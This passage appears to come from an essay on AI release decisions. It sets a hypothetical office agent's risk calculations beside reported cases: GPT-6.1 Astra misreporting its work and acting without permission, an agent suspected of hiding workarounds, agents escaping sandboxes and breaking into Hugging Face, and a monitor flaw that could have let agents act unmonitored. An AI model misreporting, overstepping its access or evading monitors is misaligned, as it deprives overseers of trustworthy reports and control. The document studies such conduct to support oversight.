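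| Gather more evidence first | A test that the company can run soon could change the decision |
| Withhold | The risk is too high for every use worth having, or nobody could stop serious harm in time |

A company intends a staged release to grow, unlike a narrow release, which it may keep narrow indefinitely. It should therefore write down in advance what evidence it needs before each expansion. Otherwise it will probably expand the release according to the sales schedule.

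Exame reports that in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep some future models inside their laboratories. A developer that withholds a model from customers but keeps using it still needs an argument that the internal use is acceptable.

Further evidence is worth a delay only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose the office company could only release the agent fully or withhold it. At 0.65%, a full release has an expected loss of 0.64*W*, where *W* is the loss from withholding a sound agent. Now suppose a month of new tests would catch half of the faulty agents that reached this stage and wrongly fail 10% of sound ones, and the delay would add a loss of 0.1*W* if the agent was sound. The expected loss would be about 0.32*W* from missed faults, 0.10*W* from false alarms and 0.09*W* from the delay. The total of 0.51*W* is less than 0.64*W*, so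 the tests would be worth the wait. If they caught only 20% of those faulty agents, the total would be 0.70*W*, and the company should skip them.

### The office company's decision

The worst-case calculation treats the fault as certain whenever the argument is unsound. The probability of the fault is 0.646% before rounding. With argument doubt at 2%, the worst case is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00646 ≈ 2.6%

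The agent fails by a wide margin, although the audit nearly halved the probability of the fault. If the company could reduce argument doubt to 0.3%, the total would be 0.94% and the agent would pass, but at 0.4% it would fail. The company would find 0.3% even harder to support than 2%.

If the reviewers used 5% as their fallback instead of certainty, the total would be 0.73% and they could release the agent. They could not release it if the correct fallback is above about 18%. A mistaken view of the agent's training might raise the fallback to 10%, and a log that had hidden real failures could raise it well above 18%. The case for a full release therefore depends on a number the reviewers can only guess.

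With a narrower use, the guess matters much less. Suppose the company lets the agent manage calendars, edit documents whose earlier versions users can restore, and draft emails that go out only after the user confirms them. People continue to handle expense claims. Suppose this removes 90% of the harm that a faulty agent would do and keeps 40% of the benefit of a sound one. The loss from releasing a faulty agent falls from 99*W* to 9.9*W*, and the loss from withholding this version of a sound agent is 0.4*W*. The limit for the narrower use is then

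0.4 / (0.4 + 9.9) ≈ 3.9%

so the agent passes even in the worst case. The next table compares the expected losses, in units of *W*. A narrow release gives up 0.6*W* if the agent is sound.

| How the reviewers treat doubt about the argument | Probability of the fault | Full release | Narrow release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.65% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Go back to 5% if the argument fails | 0.73% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
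| Assume the worst | 2.6% | 2.61 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The company should choose the narrow release, because a full release is better only if the reviewers have almost no doubt about their own argument, and then only slightly. But the narrow release would also fail in the worst case if its restrictions removed less than about 85% of the harm. The 90% estimate assumes that users read each email before they confirm it, so the company should watch some secretaries confirm emails before relying on that figure. It should also tell the client firms about the suspected fault, because their staff will bear most of the risk.

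The narrow release can also supply evidence the company lacks. Suppose it starts with three client firms, and reviewers compare the agent's reports with the harness's log on every long task where an instruction stood in the way. If this review would expose 90% of faulty agents and wrongly stop 10% of sound ones, a clean result would lower even the worst-case figure from 2.6% to about 0.3%, because the live record is evidence whether or not the earlier argument was sound. The company would still have to allow for flaws in the live review, and it would have learned very little about how the agent handles expense claims.

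### GPT-6 Astra's limited release

OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026, with much more at stake. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model broadly but at first limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Other defenders were to get access later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

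The Critical rating came from tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built another version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While attacking those, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

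OpenAI also cited test results that favoured release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests were modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

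These results are encouraging but couldn't justify an unrestricted release. If each attempt to trick the model had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The strength of the zero result depends on the number of tests. For example, zero attempts in 50 tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The tests also took place in a simulated environment, which Astra may have recognised.

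OpenAI therefore also relied on safeguards outside the model: classifiers that look for misuse, stricter treatment of riskier accounts, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and stops suspicious actions. Testing can partly establish how well these safeguards work, but how much they may obstruct honest users is a value judgement. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems.

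An outsider can check whether the public version refuses dangerous requests, but would need access to the model without its cyber safeguards to repeat the infrastructure tests. OpenAI's claim that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident is even harder to check, because it depends on records that only the company and its chosen investigators have seen.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

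OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, not always telling users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Together, these problems are almost exactly what the office company suspects in its agent.

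Poor test results were the main reason for the decision, but not the only one. GPT-6.1 would have replaced a model that OpenAI was already selling, so customers lost only the improvement. In the office company's terms, *W* was small, which lowers the acceptable risk. Jain also said OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, so withholding this version didn't waste the earlier work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. His explanation is consistent with the poor test results, since an agent that misreports its work is both unsafe and a bad product.

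It is harder to tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November despite some regressions. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, the model left more obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and OpenAI adjusted its refusals after finding it easier to trick. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse on the same measures. Without comparable scores for all three models and a published limit, outsiders can confirm only that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra.

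### The reviews OpenAI described in November

On 18 November, OpenAI described two safety reviews, one between research and internal deployment and the other between internal deployment and outside release. OpenAI tests a model's alignment and monitors it closely during internal deployment, and adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for outside release.

Starting to use a model internally deserves as much attention as releasing it publicly. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, once a model is in internal use, OpenAI's staff can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Good behavior in a sealed sandbox doesn't show whether the model would misuse this access, because it had none of it there.

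The staged process gives reviewers more chances to say no, but it could also make each approval easier. Reviewers at the second stage may treat the first approval as evidence of safety, even though it was for a different setting. The company can prevent this by starting each review with the assumptions that will no longer hold in the new setting. OpenAI could help outsiders most by publishing how often its reviewers reject or restrict a model, since a process that approves everything may provide little protection.

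### Waymo's criteria for driving software

Driverless cars offer a more mature comparison. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, approves new driving software. Reviewers assess a release against about a dozen criteria, including predicted collision risk, performance in staged and simulated near-collisions, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and the company's process for dealing with problems found on the road. People then have to judge whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

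Waymo measures how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the road, a much more demanding standard than an average driver. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, which Waymo published in 2022, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

Waymo can also check its predictions after release. Its researchers reported that its cars had substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. Konrad and colleagues note that the American road safety regulator requires operators to report specified crashes, so the company isn't the only source of crash data. But even good criteria miss some problems. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

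Developers of general-purpose models could adopt much of this. They could approve one version for one setting, judge several kinds of risk separately, and treat the ability to respond to problems as a condition of release. The measurements are much harder to copy. A crash is easy to recognise, miles give a natural measure of exposure, and insurers and police have long kept records of human driving. Nobody has comparable records of how often people misuse a chatbot's advice, or knows how many tasks to treat as equivalent to a mile. The office agent is more like Waymo's cars than GPT-6 Astra is, because its job is limited and the company can count its tasks.

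### Who decides and who checks

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership makes decisions on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Internal advisers know the system best, but they work for the people they advise. A board can overrule managers, though it usually depends on them for information. thezvi would give more people the power to block training, use or release, including the board and members of the technical staff.

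Regulators can force a company to stop, but they often act only after harm. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. For a model that could do irreversible harm, a regulator would need the power to act before release and enough expertise to use that power well, and few regulators have both.

Outside assessors could help fill the gap. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes them, are quite specific:

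- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of alignment evaluations.

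None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and none can stop a release. Transluce may come closest to checking this in a planned second assessment in early 2027, when it expects to learn how evaluation results affect release decisions.

Critics mainly object to the limits on assessors' access. In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can't read internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other staff.

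The critics are right that this isn't what Altman promised. An assessor who can speak only to approved people will have trouble learning about problems that nobody has thought to ask about. But Apollo's publication terms are better than its access. OpenAI may remove confidential information from its reports, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee said, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

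An earlier pilot shows that even limited access can be useful. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the researchers weren't free to say if it had.

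The office company can't hire four research groups, but it can ask one outside reviewer to look for flaws in the safety case, and it can give the final decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales. The reviewer should be able to tell the client firms if the company refuses them access to something important.

### Commercial pressure as a source of error

Pressure to release can distort a decision without anyone lying. After the office agent's first test, the probability of the fault was 1.16%. Suppose one reviewer agrees to lower the starting estimate from 5% to 4%, and another raises the estimate of the test's reliability from 80% to 85%. Both changes are easy to defend, and together they lower the result to about 0.7%, below the company's limit, without any new evidence. So whoever changes an estimate after seeing the results should explain why in writing, and someone who gains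 nothing from the release should check the change.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standard, but California alleges in a lawsuit that the company put growth and rapid development before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Pressure can also lead a company to withhold a sound model, for example to look careful after a public accident.

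In an essay described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that pausing its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It proposes shared capability thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Anews adds that OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can still reliably monitor their models. Shared standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution for each company, but rivals who write the standard together all gain if it is easy to meet.

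### Keeping the approval

An approval should last only while the reasons for it hold, so someone has to keep checking that they do. OpenAI adopted a useful rule for training and testing after the Hugging Face incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that when the monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, so the activity can't continue through a long debate about what the model meant.

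Alerts have to come early enough for people to act on them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A real case in September is better evidence, because the designers had already studied the incident used in the replay. In September, a model in training reached the live internet, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. ITHome reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and that a new system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

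The office company needs triggers for withdrawing the agent that it can apply without a debate. Suppose reviewers check 300 long tasks a month in which an instruction blocked the agent's progress, and the company withdraws the agent if they find two hidden workarounds. An agent that hides a workaround in one of every 50 such tasks would trigger the withdrawal in its first month about 98% of the time. One that does so in one of every 1,000 would trigger it about 4% of the time. A single case that leaked confidential information should be enough to withdraw the agent. The company should name the person who gives the order and a deputy for when that person is away.

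A new model from the supplier, a different system prompt or wider permissions should also end the approval. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. These commitments are useful but weaker than an approval that expires after six months unless someone makes the case for renewing it, because a model stays in use if nobody finishes its scheduled review.

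### Verification Coverage

Verification Coverage, the measure of a deployment's checks that Konrad and colleagues propose, has six components:

| Component | What it asks | The office agent, if it could reject expense claims |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the approved use? | Present: the harness logs every task |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | Present: reviewers compare reports with the log |
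| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures and changes after release? | Present: monthly reviews |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named person or body responsible? | Present: the head of operations |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Missing |
| Revocation readiness | Are there triggers and procedures for withdrawal? | Present: the two-case rule |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and 0 if it isn't. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a single 0 blocks the deployment until the developer redesigns it. An average would give the office agent 83%, even though an employee can't appeal a wrongly rejected claim to a person. The rule also makes clear what the company needs to fix. It can add that appeal, or leave expense claims out, as the narrow release does.

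The rule looks too strict when applied to existing practice. Konrad and colleagues rate medical devices, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each component. Each area gets at least one low rating, so the rule would block all five if a low rating counted as a zero. Autonomous systems score low on contestability because pedestrians and other bystanders have little say. That is a deficiency, but if driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, banning them until pedestrians have an appeal process would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

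Konrad and colleagues partly allow for this, because only a required component can block a deployment, and they insist on the rule mainly for high-stakes uses. But somebody then has to decide which components to require, and the outcome depends heavily on that choice. Accountability and a means of withdrawal seem necessary for almost any system that can do serious harm, because without them nobody has to act when evidence of harm appears. Monitoring should be compulsory wherever behaviour may change after release. An appeal process matters most for a system that makes decisions about individuals, such as one that handles expense claims, and much less for a tool that arranges meetings.

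The rule can also be too lenient. An agent with a 30% chance of having the suspected fault could score 1 on all six components, because none of them limits the fault's probability. Konrad and colleagues accept that a full score only makes a deployment eligible for consideration. The office company would still need its own limit on risk, and someone willing to apply it even when clients like the agent.
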